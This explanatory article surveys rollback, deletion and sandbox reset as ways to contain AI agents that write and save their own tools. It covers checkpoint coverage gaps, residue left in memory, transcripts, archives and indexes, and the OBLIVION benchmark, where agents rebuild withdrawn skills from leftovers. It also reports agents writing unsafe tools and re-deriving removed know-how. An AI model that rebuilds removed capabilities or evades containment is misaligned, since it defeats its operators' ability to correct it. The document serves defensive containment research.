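# Rollback and deletion as containment for AI agents that write their own tools

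## What are self-written tools, and what would undoing them mean?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on files, programs and online services as well as answer questions. Some agents also write their own tools, which are scripts, functions or sets of instructions that they save after one task and reuse in later ones. These tools are useful because they remain after the conversation that produced them, which is also why a bad one causes problems for the operator, the person or company running the agent.

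An operator can try to undo a self-written tool with remedies from ordinary computing, which are to delete the tool, restore the system from an earlier saved copy, or replace the machine the agent worked on with a new one. These remedies are a form of containment when the operator uses them to keep the agent's abilities and effects within limits by undoing whatever exceeded them. Whether they work depends on what the agent left behind and where, which depends on how the agent got the tool.

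### From one task to a stored tool

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop in its simplest form. The agent receives an observation, such as a request or an error message; the model reasons about it; the agent acts; and the result becomes the next observation. Most current agents can act by writing and running code, often inside a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine. Writing a tool is therefore an ordinary step for these agents, because they already write code to complete tasks and can save it with one more action.

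Researchers mostly call a self-written tool a "skill", and they use the word loosely. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviews 124 papers, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026 and two from 2023, and finds the word used for six different things: program code, lessons in plain language, packages of instructions with files attached, small trained additions to a model, records of past runs, and labels for a role. Zhou and colleagues would keep "tool" for a single operation, such as a web search, and "skill" for the know-how of using operations well. The difference matters little for undoing them, so "self-written tool" here covers both code and instructions, provided the agent wrote them and can use them again. The place where they are stored is called the skill library.

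The pattern goes back to Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built it on GPT-4, which they could query but not retrain, so the agent stored what it learned outside the model, in a library of programs.

One component of Voyager proposed a task, such as making a stone shovel. GPT-4 wrote a function for it, Voyager ran the function in the game, and the game's messages and any program errors went back to GPT-4 for another try. A second instance of GPT-4 judged from the task and the state of the game whether the attempt had succeeded, and supplied a critique if it hadn't. After four failed rounds, Voyager moved on to another task. After a success, it added the function to the library, filed under an embedding of a short description. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For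 each new task, Voyager computed an embedding of a rough plan and retrieved the five programs whose descriptions had the closest embeddings.

Voyager put those five programs in the prompt, and GPT-4 could call them from new code. The prompt also included an instruction that each function "will be reused for building more complex functions", so newer programs came to depend on older ones. A tool, note or summary that an agent writes with the help of an earlier one is a descendant of it, and Voyager's design filled its library with descendants.

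Wang and colleagues then tested how much the library helped. They emptied Voyager's inventory, put it in a newly generated world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. With its library, Voyager completed all 12 attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average, depending on the task. Without a library, it completed 11, averaging 26 to 36 rounds. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different agent that had previously failed all 12 attempts, and it completed four.

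These results give mixed evidence on whether deleting a tool removes the ability it provides. The library held real ability, which still worked in an entirely new world and could be used by another agent. But Voyager could do most of those four tasks without the library, only more slowly, because GPT-4 could write the programs again from scratch. The numbers are small, and the agent without a library had never had one, which is not quite the same as losing one. The library mattered more in the longer exploration runs, where the version without it stopped making much progress in the later stages.

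### Two current forms

Most self-written tools now look more like small folders than like Voyager's bare functions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced this folder format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and released it as an open standard that December. Each folder holds a file named SKILL.md, with a name, a description and instructions, and may also hold scripts and reference material. According to the Agent Skills guide *What are skills*, the agent reads only names and descriptions at startup, opens the full instructions when a task seems to match, and runs the scripts if it needs them.

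People wrote the early packages. Anthropic said it hoped agents would one day create, edit and evaluate skills on their own, and some products now let agents at least create and edit them. One is Nous Research's Hermes Agent. Its documentation, *Skills System*, lists the actions the agent can use to create, patch and delete its own skills. It saves a skill when it has worked out a procedure worth repeating, overcome errors, or been corrected by a user. By default, it can change its skill library without approval, including during a background review after it has answered the user. An operator who wants to approve each change first has to turn that setting on.

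*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a process with more checks. The agent specifies the skill it lacks, and the system generates the instructions, the scripts and, for some skills that contain code, a set of tests. A skill with tests must pass them in a sandbox before it can enter the library. Skills without tests get a weaker check of whether they run and fit the task they came from. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't guarantee correctness, understandably, since the same system generates both the script and its tests. Once a skill is in the library, the agent keeps a file of notes beside it about odd input formats and known failures, and writes more general lessons into a separate long-term memory. It can also merge overlapping skills and remove those that keep failing from the active catalog.

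This machinery is worth the complexity because it improves the agent's performance. On 75 tasks from a benchmark called SkillsBench, the agent scored 46.95% without skills and 53.42% with skills it had made. When Lin and colleagues gave the same skills to Hermes Agent, its score rose from 37.24% to 51.90%.

The other current form is the saved subagent. A subagent is a small agent that does part of a job for a main agent. In *AgentFactory* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the main agent splits a problem into parts, writes a Python script to serve as the subagent for each part, and runs the scripts in a separate workspace for that task. If they succeed, it moves the ones worth keeping into a permanent library, each with a SKILL.md file that explains its use. When the main agent later faces a similar task, it looks through the saved subagents, runs a likely one and rewrites its code if it fails.

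On a second batch of 15 tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, the main agent produced an average of 2,971 tokens (word fragments) per task, compared with 7,022 for an agent that solved everything from scratch. The count leaves out the tokens the subagents used, so the true saving is smaller. It matters more to an operator that Zhang and colleagues also moved saved subagents out of their system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the documentation for two of them, one that transcribes audio and one that fills in online spreadsheets, and used both. An export like that leaves two copies, and the original system's library controls only one of them.

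### Why an operator would want a tool back

The following case is an invention. An accounts agent writes a tool on Monday that matches invoices to payments. The tool works on Monday's invoices, so the agent saves it. By Friday there are:

- one entry in the skill library;
- a second tool that calls the first;
- a note in the agent's memory about how to match invoices;
- a nightly job that runs the tool;
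- 12 changed supplier records;
- 40 sent emails.

Then somebody in the accounts department notices that the tool is faulty and has been pairing some invoices with the wrong payments.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how often agents get into trouble with tools they wrote during harmless work, without anyone attacking them. They prepared 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different type of known security weakness. In the first task, a user asked for something innocent, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could write a tool for it and keep it. The second task looked much the same but involved a risk, such as an archive that might have come from someone with bad intentions. Shao and colleagues ran eight models through all 25 pairs, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the agent handled the second task safely.

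On average, the agents failed in 65.5% of cases, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. (Shao and colleagues write "over 76%" in their introduction, which fits only the worst model.) The judge found that the stored tool was itself unsafe in 34.5% of all cases, averaged over the models. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a check that the new situation called for.

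| Model | Unsafe overall | Unsafe tool | Unsafe use of a sound tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |

That split is the most useful part of the experiment here, because deleting a tool with a hole in it removes the hole, at least from the library, but does much less about careless use of a sound tool. In one of a handful of more realistic cases that Shao and colleagues wrote by hand, an agent made a tool that strips names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. It later ran the tool on medical records, where the ages and postal codes left in place can be enough to identify a patient. If an operator deleted that tool,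 the agent might well make the same mistake with the next one.

I would not rely on the exact figures. With only 25 cases per model, each case changes a model's score by four percentage points. One of the tested models also served as the judge, and it scored best. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The 65.5% figure also has no baseline showing how an agent would have done on the follow-up tasks without a stored tool, so we can't separate the harm added by reuse from mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

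A newer experiment, *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), does make that comparison. Agents worked through sequences of 21 tasks, nine of them malicious and the rest ordinary. Every task began in a new container with a new conversation, and only the skill library carried over. The last three tasks were ordinary ones in a fresh session, used to test whether agents did more harm with the library they had built up than with the one they had started from. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, and 15 went on to cause harm in the fresh session. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with ordinary ones, the average rate of harm in that session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

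All 21 combinations ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the rates may not carry over to others. But only the library passed from task to task, so the extra harm came through the library, and an operator who cleared everything else would not have stopped it.

### Three ways to undo, and three things to undo

A checkpoint is a saved copy of some defined part of an agent's state, such as the conversation, the files in the sandbox, the library, or some combination. A rollback returns that part to the checkpoint, so its effect depends on what was saved. *AgentRewind* (2026), for example, describes a system that restores the agent's context (the text the model is working from) and its environment together. Deletion removes a tool from the library and leaves the rest alone. A reset discards the sandbox and starts a new one from a fixed image, the template for every new sandbox. Residue is whatever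 still carries the removed tool or its effects afterwards.

In the invoice case, these have different effects. Deleting the library entry on Friday leaves a second tool that still calls the deleted one, and a nightly job that may fail or, if it has its own copy of the code, keep running. Rolling the library back to Sunday removes both tools, along with any good ones the agent wrote that week. Resetting the sandbox may remove neither tool, since many systems deliberately keep the library outside it.

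An operator who wants to undo a self-written tool may want to delete the stored tool, remove the ability it gave the agent, or reverse the effects the agent had with it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a related distinction between an agent's "epistemic state", meaning its context and accumulated information, and the state of the outside world. According to the paper, shortening the context can always roll back the epistemic state, but the world can be rolled back only in part. The distinction is good, but a skill library fits it badly. The library is information the agent has accumulated, but it is stored on disk, so shortening the context doesn't change it. Li treats the library as a separate part of the agent's state, which seems more accurate.

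The stored tool is the easiest of the three to remove because it is a file or a folder, and someone who knows where all the copies are can delete them.

An ability can be spread across several places. In the invoice case, it is partly in the two tools and partly in the memory note, from which the agent could work out the method again. Some of it was in the model from the start, and the model can rewrite the tool. Much of the research on rollback for agents also has a goal other than containment. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent that has gone down a wrong path can ask to return to an earlier state while keeping a lesson about what went wrong. Keeping the lesson makes sense if the aim is to finish the task, but an operator trying to remove an ability wants the lesson removed too.

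The effects include the 40 emails and the changes to the 12 supplier records. Restoring a checkpoint cannot recall the emails, which are already in other people's inboxes. The agent had permission to change the records, but as Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?*, permission to use a tool does not establish that anyone can reverse a mistake made with it. The old entries can be restored if they were saved before the agent overwrote them.

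## What does a checkpoint restore?

What a rollback undoes depends on what the checkpoint saved. Products save very different things but describe them with the same words, such as "checkpoint", "rewind" and "rollback". In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 agent systems and grouped them by what a rollback restores. Some save only the framework's records, such as the conversation and the remaining steps. Others also save the files in a project folder. A few save the whole machine the agent works on, including running programs.

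Developers built these checkpoint systems mostly so that an agent could recover from a crash or a wrong turn. After a crash, anything the checkpoint missed is lost. An operator who rolls back a running system to remove a self-written tool has nearly the opposite problem, because anything the checkpoint missed is still there.

### The conversation

The simplest checkpoint saves only the conversation. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that this was enough when agents only answered questions, because an agent could undo a mistake by cutting off the end of its prompt. It is no longer enough now that agents install packages and delete files, because shortening the prompt doesn't restore a deleted file.

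Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, lets a developer choose a request and undo it along with all later ones. According to Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, this rewind restores the data and saved files that belong to the session. It doesn't restore anything the toolkit stores for the user or for the whole application, and developers have to repair any outside systems themselves. The undone requests stay in the log for debugging and auditing, but the system no longer shows them to the model.

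This works badly for an agent with a skill library. The library has to outlast a session, so a developer would naturally store it at the user or application level, which the rewind doesn't affect. In the invoice case, the agent would forget writing the matching tool, then find it in the library the next time it had invoices to match. It would also forget anything it had learned about the tool's faults during the conversation.

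Frameworks differ in what their checkpoints save. LangGraph, which runs an agent as a graph of steps, saves messages, intermediate results and pending steps. CrewAI, which coordinates teams of agents, also saves the agents' memory, so restoring a checkpoint can remove a note from memory as well as a message. According to Wu and colleagues, neither framework saves the files that the agents changed. After restoring a checkpoint, LangGraph also reruns the steps that came after it, which can repeat an action such as a payment.

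### The files a product tracks

Coding agents usually save project files too, though rarely all of them. Claude Code makes a checkpoint at every user prompt, and the user can restore the code, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic's documentation, the checkpoints cover edits that Claude made with its file-editing tools. They don't cover changes made by shell commands, most edits by subagents or, usually, changes made by the user or another session. A restore also skips symbolic links and hard-linked files. Claude Code keeps the file copies for the 100 latest checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved a checkpoint.

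The gap is widest for shell commands. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than *Safe to Resume?*, recorded agents working on Terminal-Bench and found that 60.4% of all tool calls ran a shell command. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, which pushes that figure up. But even an agent that writes a script with an editing tool will often run it from the shell, and a rewind then removes the script but not its effects. In the invoice case, if the agent had set up the nightly job with a shell command, Claude Code could remove the matching tool and leave the job in place.

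Hermes Agent tries to narrow this gap by taking a checkpoint before the agent uses its file tools and before any shell command on a list of those that tend to destroy data, such as commands that delete, move or overwrite files. No such list can be complete, because the text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. A command that runs a script looks the same whether the script prints one line or rewrites a database. Of the 12,483 shell commands in the Crab recordings, only 5.3% visibly redirected output and 1.0% visibly started a background job.

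Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* lists further limits. Checkpoints are off by default. When they are on, Hermes skips files over 10 MB and folders with more than 50,000 files, and it takes no checkpoints of work inside a container. An operator who sensibly runs the agent in a container therefore loses this way of undoing its work. The listed triggers also don't include the separate actions Hermes uses to create and change skills, so a new skill may not get a checkpoint.

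Hermes also protects the user's work during a rollback, which helps an ordinary user but can hinder an operator who is removing a tool. The system records a fingerprint of every file the agent writes with its file tools. By default, a rollback restores only files that still match their fingerprints and treats the others as the user's edits. Suppose somebody in accounts corrected one line of the matching script on Wednesday. On Friday, the default rollback would keep the script and report it as a hand edit. By the same rule, it would seem to keep a script that the agent had written through the shell. The operator can request a full restore, but has to know that the option exists.

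Before rolling back, Hermes saves the current state so that the user can reverse the rollback. The rollback removes the faulty tool from the project folder, but a copy stays on disk in the checkpoint store. Replit, a service for building apps with an agent, also lets users roll forward to a later checkpoint after a rollback. These features help users recover from mistakes, but they leave copies that containment would need to remove.

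Replit's checkpoints cover more than those of Claude Code or Hermes Agent. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says a checkpoint saves project files, installed packages, the conversation, the agent's memory of the project and the contents of the database. A rollback restores the database only if the user ticks a box, and then only the development database. The production database, which the finished app uses, needs a separate restore. The agent's memory is missing from the list of what a rollback brings back, so operators can't be sure that a rollback restores the agent's earlier know-how.

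Research systems at this level have similar exceptions. *AgentRewind* restores the files in the agent's workspace but leaves excluded files unchanged, including configuration files that hold secrets. It also doesn't change the history of a Git repository at the top level of the workspace. Git stores successive versions of a project, so if the agent had committed its tool there, the rewind would remove the file but leave a commit from which the agent could recover it.

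### Whole file systems and running programs

Saving the whole file system closes most of these gaps because it captures changes to files regardless of which program made them. It can also be fast. In the Crab work, Wu and colleagues measured at most 22 milliseconds per snapshot using ZFS, a file system with built-in snapshots.

A file snapshot doesn't capture programs that are already running. A program that loaded the invoice tool on Monday can keep using it after the file is gone from the disk. Dong and colleagues describe how a running program keeps old contents in memory if only the files are restored, and how it works on files that have since changed if only the program is restored. For the same reason, DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), a Columbia University system for saving live terminal sessions, covers background jobs, activated software environments and shell state.

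The Crab experiments give some idea of how often this matters. Wu and colleagues took 50 tasks that an agent had completed, interrupted each at a random point, and tried three ways to continue. They ran the experiment once by replaying the recorded actions and once with a live model that could react to what it found.

| What came back after the interruption | Tasks solved, replay | Tasks solved, live model |
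|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Nothing (the agent started again) | 100% | 100% |

The live model could sometimes repair what was missing. This helped a lot when it had only the conversation, but when the files were restored too, its repairs sometimes made things worse. Starting the task again always worked, but the median task took 1.81 times as long in replay and 1.55 times as long with the live model.

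The replay column is more useful for containment because the model couldn't improvise. In about half the tasks, the work depended on something that was in neither the conversation nor the files. A crash destroys that state, but it survives when an operator rolls back the files of a sandbox that is still running.

Saving running programs takes much longer than saving files. Wu and colleagues took 47 seconds to save 64 programs at once, each using a gigabyte of memory. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, saving everything after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Crab avoids most of this delay by monitoring, from outside the sandbox, what each turn changes in the operating system. It then saves the files, the programs, both or neither, mostly while the agent is waiting for the model's next response. More than 75% of turns changed nothing that a recovery would need. In the main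 evaluation, Crab recovered correctly every time and added at most 1.9% to the running time, even with one crash per task.

DeltaBox always saves files and programs together, but only the parts that have changed. For the files, it freezes the current layer and puts an empty one on top to receive new changes. For the programs, it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process in memory. To roll back, it kills the running process, switches to the old file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. Dong and colleagues compared the cost with that of other methods:

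| Method | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Files | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Docker commit and restart | Files | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Firecracker snapshot | Programs and memory | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
| CubeSandbox | Both | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | Both | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Both | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

The last three rows are measurements on the same set of software-repair tasks, and the others are approximate ranges. DeltaBox takes longer to restore, about 0.009 seconds, when the frozen copy is no longer in memory. At these speeds, time is hardly a reason to skip a checkpoint before an agent does something risky.

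DeltaBox is fast, but it rolls back only the files in the task's own repository. Its checkpoint doesn't cover files elsewhere on the same virtual machine or the machine's operating-system kernel. A skill library stored outside the repository would therefore remain unchanged after a rollback.

### The whole machine

E2B, which rents out cloud sandboxes, saves the entire virtual machine, including its file system, memory and running programs. Restoring means starting a new sandbox from the snapshot. This kind of checkpoint captures almost everything in the machine, but not changes the agent made elsewhere.

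A checkpoint of the sandbox may not include the agent itself. In *Crab*, Wu and colleagues distinguish agents that run inside their sandbox from agents that run elsewhere and send commands to it. If the agent runs elsewhere, an operator can roll back the entire sandbox and the agent will still have its conversation, its memory and any skill library it keeps outside the sandbox. In both cases, the checkpoint excludes remote databases, mailboxes and payment systems.

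E2B keeps snapshots until someone deletes them, and one snapshot can start any number of sandboxes. Every sandbox started from a snapshot taken on Tuesday would contain the faulty invoice tool. An old snapshot can also bring back flaws that somebody has since fixed.

Restoring parts of a system to different times can be worse than not restoring them at all. *Safe to Resume?* describes a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the result and records that it is clean. A rollback then restores the project files from before the cleanup but keeps the agent's later record. The agent may now release the infected version as verified, even though the scan was genuine and the rollback worked as designed. Wu and colleagues tested five systems on 347 recorded tasks and found that mismatches between restored and unrestored state recurred across designs. An operator could cause one by deleting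 a bad tool and later, for an unrelated reason, restoring the project files from before the deletion. The tool would be back, but the agent's notes would still list it as deleted.

### When exact restoration is possible

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring something exactly. First, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Second, whoever is undoing the action must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. Third, nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. An audit log can meet the first requirement and fail the other two.

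They use these requirements to define five classes of action, and have assigned a class to each of 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing changed | Act alone | 333 |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Act, then notify | 31 |
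| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are in R4 and only 31 are in R1. The 40 emails in the invoice case belong in R4 because Waghmare and Sufi count any deliberate message to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. The supplier records could be in R1 if the system saved the old entries first and no outsider has acted on the new ones.

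The 115 is a count of labels, not a measured rate of irreversible actions. A tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, so one irreversible use puts it in R4 unless a rule makes an exception for its safer uses. The figures also aren't weighted by how often agents use each tool. The labels are drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi wrote and audited with AI assistance.

Their check on the labels wasn't independent. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI system's proposals in batches. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 put the tool in a less reversible class, and six put it in a more reversible one. The disagreement was greatest over R1, the restorable class, where Sufi kept one of the registry's 31 tools and moved the other 30 to less reversible classes. Because both sets of labels were made with AI assistance, the comparison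 can't settle which labels are right, but it suggests that even the registry's small count of restorable tools may be too high.

Tool makers' labels don't resolve the matter either. The protocol lets makers attach hints to a tool, such as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi translated those hints into their classes, the results differed from their own classification for 118 of 481 comparable tools, partly because no hint marks an action as compensable.

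The recovery experiments are stronger evidence, since they checked what was actually in the files and databases afterwards. For files, an agent's edit came first and sometimes a second person's edit followed. Waghmare and Sufi then compared three ways to undo the agent's edit, on four versions of a test file:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
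|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erased their work | Left the file for a person to decide | Removed the agent's edit, kept theirs |
| Someone edited the same line | Erased their work | Left the file for a person to decide | Left the file for a person to decide |

All four versions gave the same results. The whole-file restore returned the file to its starting state, as a checkpoint is meant to, but this also erased a colleague's work. In a fourth scenario, the system couldn't save the earlier state, so it didn't apply the agent's edit.

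In Git, undoing an ordinary commit (a saved version of the project) worked. But when another contributor had added a commit after the agent's, the command to go back one step removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, but an operator who didn't check the history would have believed the agent's change was gone. In another test, the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work. Undoing it restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge had been under way.

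The tests with SQLite, a small database program, turned up similar problems:

- The agent created a table and the undo deleted it. This normally restored the database, but with one common setting it left an empty internal table behind.
- When someone had added a row to the agent's new table, deleting the table erased the row too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have called the undo a success.
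- The database's own rollback command did nothing to an update that the agent's tool had already made final. Writing back the saved values did work, as long as nobody had changed the same row since.

This suggests restoring each of the 12 supplier records only if it still holds the value the agent wrote. A person needs to review any record that somebody has changed since then.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on the program. Waghmare and Sufi typed unsaved text into a web form, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost text from a rich text editor.

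They also tested whether the classes could be used to stop bad actions beforehand. Using 2,158 recorded agent runs, they worked out where a gate based on the classes would have paused for approval. It would have paused at all 29 harmful actions they could trace to an attack, compared with 18 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have paused only nine more times than the rule. Its whole advantage came from treating web pages as a possible route for leaking data. They did not rerun the agents, so the test does not show how the agents would have responded to a pause.

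All the recovery tests used small, artificial examples on local machines, and the later edits were made one at a time, never during the rollback. The tests don't measure how often a rollback erases someone's work in practice, but they show that it can happen even when every step works as designed.

### Rollbacks that keep the lesson

The gaps so far are mostly limits that developers accepted for speed or convenience. In some newer systems, part of what survives a rollback is kept deliberately.

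*AgentRewind* lets a stuck agent ask for a list of earlier checkpoints and choose one. The agent must also write a note about what it tried and what to do differently. The system restores the conversation and the workspace together, then inserts the new note and all earlier ones into the conversation. In one task, an agent building a catalog of image files used a wrong setting that overwrote damaged files it was supposed to preserve. It went back to just before that step with a note about the setting, and finished the task.

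On 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, agents that carried on after a failure succeeded 62.2% of the time, and agents with AgentRewind succeeded 87.8% of the time. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Without its notes, AgentRewind succeeded on only 51.2% of the 82 tasks, which was worse than never rewinding. This is likely because the researchers had set the model to always pick its most probable output, so it would tend to repeat a mistake when returned to the same situation with the same prompt.

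A comparison method in the same experiment is closer to what an operator might do. It completely reset the files and the conversation after each failure and passed on only a written record of what had gone wrong. It succeeded on 78.0% of the 82 tasks, so the written record carried a lot of useful knowledge. The result didn't generalize to Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the same method scored 70.8%, worse than continuing without a reset.

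*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* calls its version rollback-induced reflection, and the design is easy to state in symbols. At step t, the environment is in state s(t), the agent's current history is h(t), and there is a separate memory M. A rollback to an earlier step r makes this change:

(s(t), h(t), M) → (s(r), h(r), M⁺)

A rollback restores the environment and the history to the checkpoint, but updates the memory to M⁺, which includes lessons from the abandoned attempt. M⁺ holds the goal, facts about the environment and its tools, milestones and routes from earlier attempts, and an analysis of the latest failure. The designers leave out the agent's current situation so that the agent won't believe it still has something the rollback removed.

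Across three benchmarks and three models, the method's average success rate was between 3.04 and 6.57 percentage points above the best competing method for each model. It lost one of the nine individual comparisons. The researchers also separated the two components on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V3:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No special recovery method | 67.89% |
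| Rollback without the lessons | 69.37% |
| Lessons without rollback | 70.48% |
| Both | 76.75% |

Neither component did much alone.

The same design is a problem for an operator who uses rollback to remove know-how. To be useful after a rollback, the memory has to contain what the agent learned and sit outside the checkpoint, where the rollback won't erase it. In the invoice case, such a rollback could remove both tools but keep a note on how to match invoices, perhaps with the faulty rule recorded as something that worked. The operator would need to find that memory and clear it or restore an earlier copy. Neither group was trying to contain an agent, and neither tested how much of a removed tool an agent could recover from its notes.

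An operator removing a tool would also want to choose the checkpoint and inspect anything that survives the rollback. In AgentRewind, the agent chooses the checkpoint and writes the note that survives. Rollback-induced reflection gives those jobs to separate reviewing components, but they run on the same model as the agent.

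## What is left after a tool is deleted from the library?

An operator who doesn't want to roll back a week of work can delete only the faulty invoice tool. The agent can no longer retrieve the tool from the library, but its content may remain in:

- transcripts of the conversations in which the agent wrote or used the tool;
- memory notes, such as the one about how to match invoices;
- the search index that the agent used to find the tool;
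- tool descriptions, which give the model a tool's name, purpose and inputs;
- archives, backups and change logs;
- descendants, such as the second invoice tool.

### Copies outside the library

The nearest copy is often in the current conversation. In Claude Code, removing a skill from its folder takes effect without a restart. But if the agent has already used the skill, Anthropic explains, the instructions stay in the conversation as a message for the rest of the session, and Claude Code doesn't read the file again. When Claude Code summarizes a long conversation to shorten it, it attaches the latest copy of each used skill, up to 5,000 tokens per skill and 25,000 in total. So an agent could still be following the invoice instructions on Friday afternoon after the operator deleted the file at noon.

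Starting a new session removes that copy from the model's context, but the agent may be able to look up the old session. Teknium's *Session Librarian* describes a skill, included with Hermes Agent, that finds past sessions on a topic and summarizes the decisions made in them. A search for invoice matching could bring back the method along with the conversation.

Hermes also keeps archives. Nous Research's *Curator* describes a background process that tidies the skill library but never deletes a skill by itself. By default, it moves skills that have gone unused for 30 days into an archive folder and keeps them there forever. It skips any skill that a scheduled job refers to, so a nightly invoice job could keep the faulty tool in the active library indefinitely. An operator can purge the archive, but Hermes first saves the purged files in a change log, and one command restores them. The same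 log can also restore a skill that the agent deleted outright. The log drops its oldest entries once it passes 5 MB, and the operator can turn it off. Someone who wants to remove a skill from Hermes completely therefore has to check the library, the archive, the snapshots and the files stored for the log.

Those are at least separate files that a person can find. Content that has moved into other text is harder to find. Hermes has an optional step that merges overlapping skills into broader ones. Its background review can also write a lesson into any skill the agent has learned from, including one that a person wrote. Part of the invoice tool could end up inside a hand-written accounting skill, and a person couldn't tell from the skill's name that it was there.

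Some research systems move knowledge around like this by design. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a research agent that works in repeated rounds and drops any skill it hasn't selected for five rounds in a row. According to the paper, this deletion changes only the live list of skills, and leaves the history of attempts and a separate set of standing rules as they were. A successful skill can also become a standing rule, which the system removes from the library and includes in every later prompt. An operator who searched the library for that skill wouldn't find it, even though the agent would be seeing it more often than before.

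In *SpatialCraft* (2026), the agent attaches notes from experience to particular skills. When the system removes a skill, its notes become general, "so tactical knowledge outlives the procedure in which it was learned." Deleting a skill therefore makes its notes apply more widely. This is sensible if the skill was merely clumsy, but wrong if the operator deleted it because the method was bad. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does distinguish between reasons for removal. Its system records the skills it removed as harmful and permanently excludes them from the library, but skills it retired because the model no longer needed them may come back.

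Search indexes can keep a fainter trace of a deleted tool, because many use soft deletion, which makes searches skip an entry but leaves its embedding in the file. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports an attempt to turn the embeddings of 500 soft-deleted Wikipedia records back into text. The reconstructions scored 0.858 on a measure of similar meaning and 0.207 on a measure of shared wording, where 1 is a perfect match. Even loosely related texts tend to score high on the first measure, so the second is probably the better guide. Someone is unlikely to recover a working script from an index, since that requires the exact code, but might recover the gist of a one-line rule.

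### Rebuilding a removed skill

Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVION*, tested whether leftovers like these are enough to rebuild a removed skill. Their benchmark has 160 scripted cases, all in a local workspace with dummy data. In the 88 attack cases, the owner has withdrawn a skill, but some material about it remains in places such as an archive, a transcript or the agent's memory. The agent has only basic tools for tasks such as reading files, searching memory and writing to the workspace.

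They write each attack as a path:

w = (s, t₁, …, tₘ, k, e)

Here s is the leftover material, t₁ to tₘ are the steps that transform it, k is the place where the rebuilt skill becomes lasting or usable, and e is an effect a program can check. In the invoice case, s might be Monday's transcript. The agent would extract the matching rule, write a new script around it and save the script in the library (k), where a new entry would appear (e).

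An attack succeeds only if an automatic check finds the effect within the step limit. The agent gets no credit for reading the old material or explaining how the skill worked. This is a good test because a model can describe a procedure convincingly without having restored anything.

Without a defense, all 88 attacks succeeded. Of these, 24 put the skill back into a tool registry, 16 ended in a simulated action on the outside world, and eight ended in a simulated run of code. With Shan and colleagues' defense, ten attacks (11.4%) succeeded.

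One defense has two parts. The first searches the registry, memory index, files, transcripts and tool descriptions for the withdrawn skill and removes it from all of them in one coordinated operation. The second is there in case the cleanup misses something. It labels material derived from the withdrawn skill, carries the label through each later step, and checks for it before the agent saves, registers or runs anything. The agent may still read and summarize old files, since banning this would block a lot of ordinary work.

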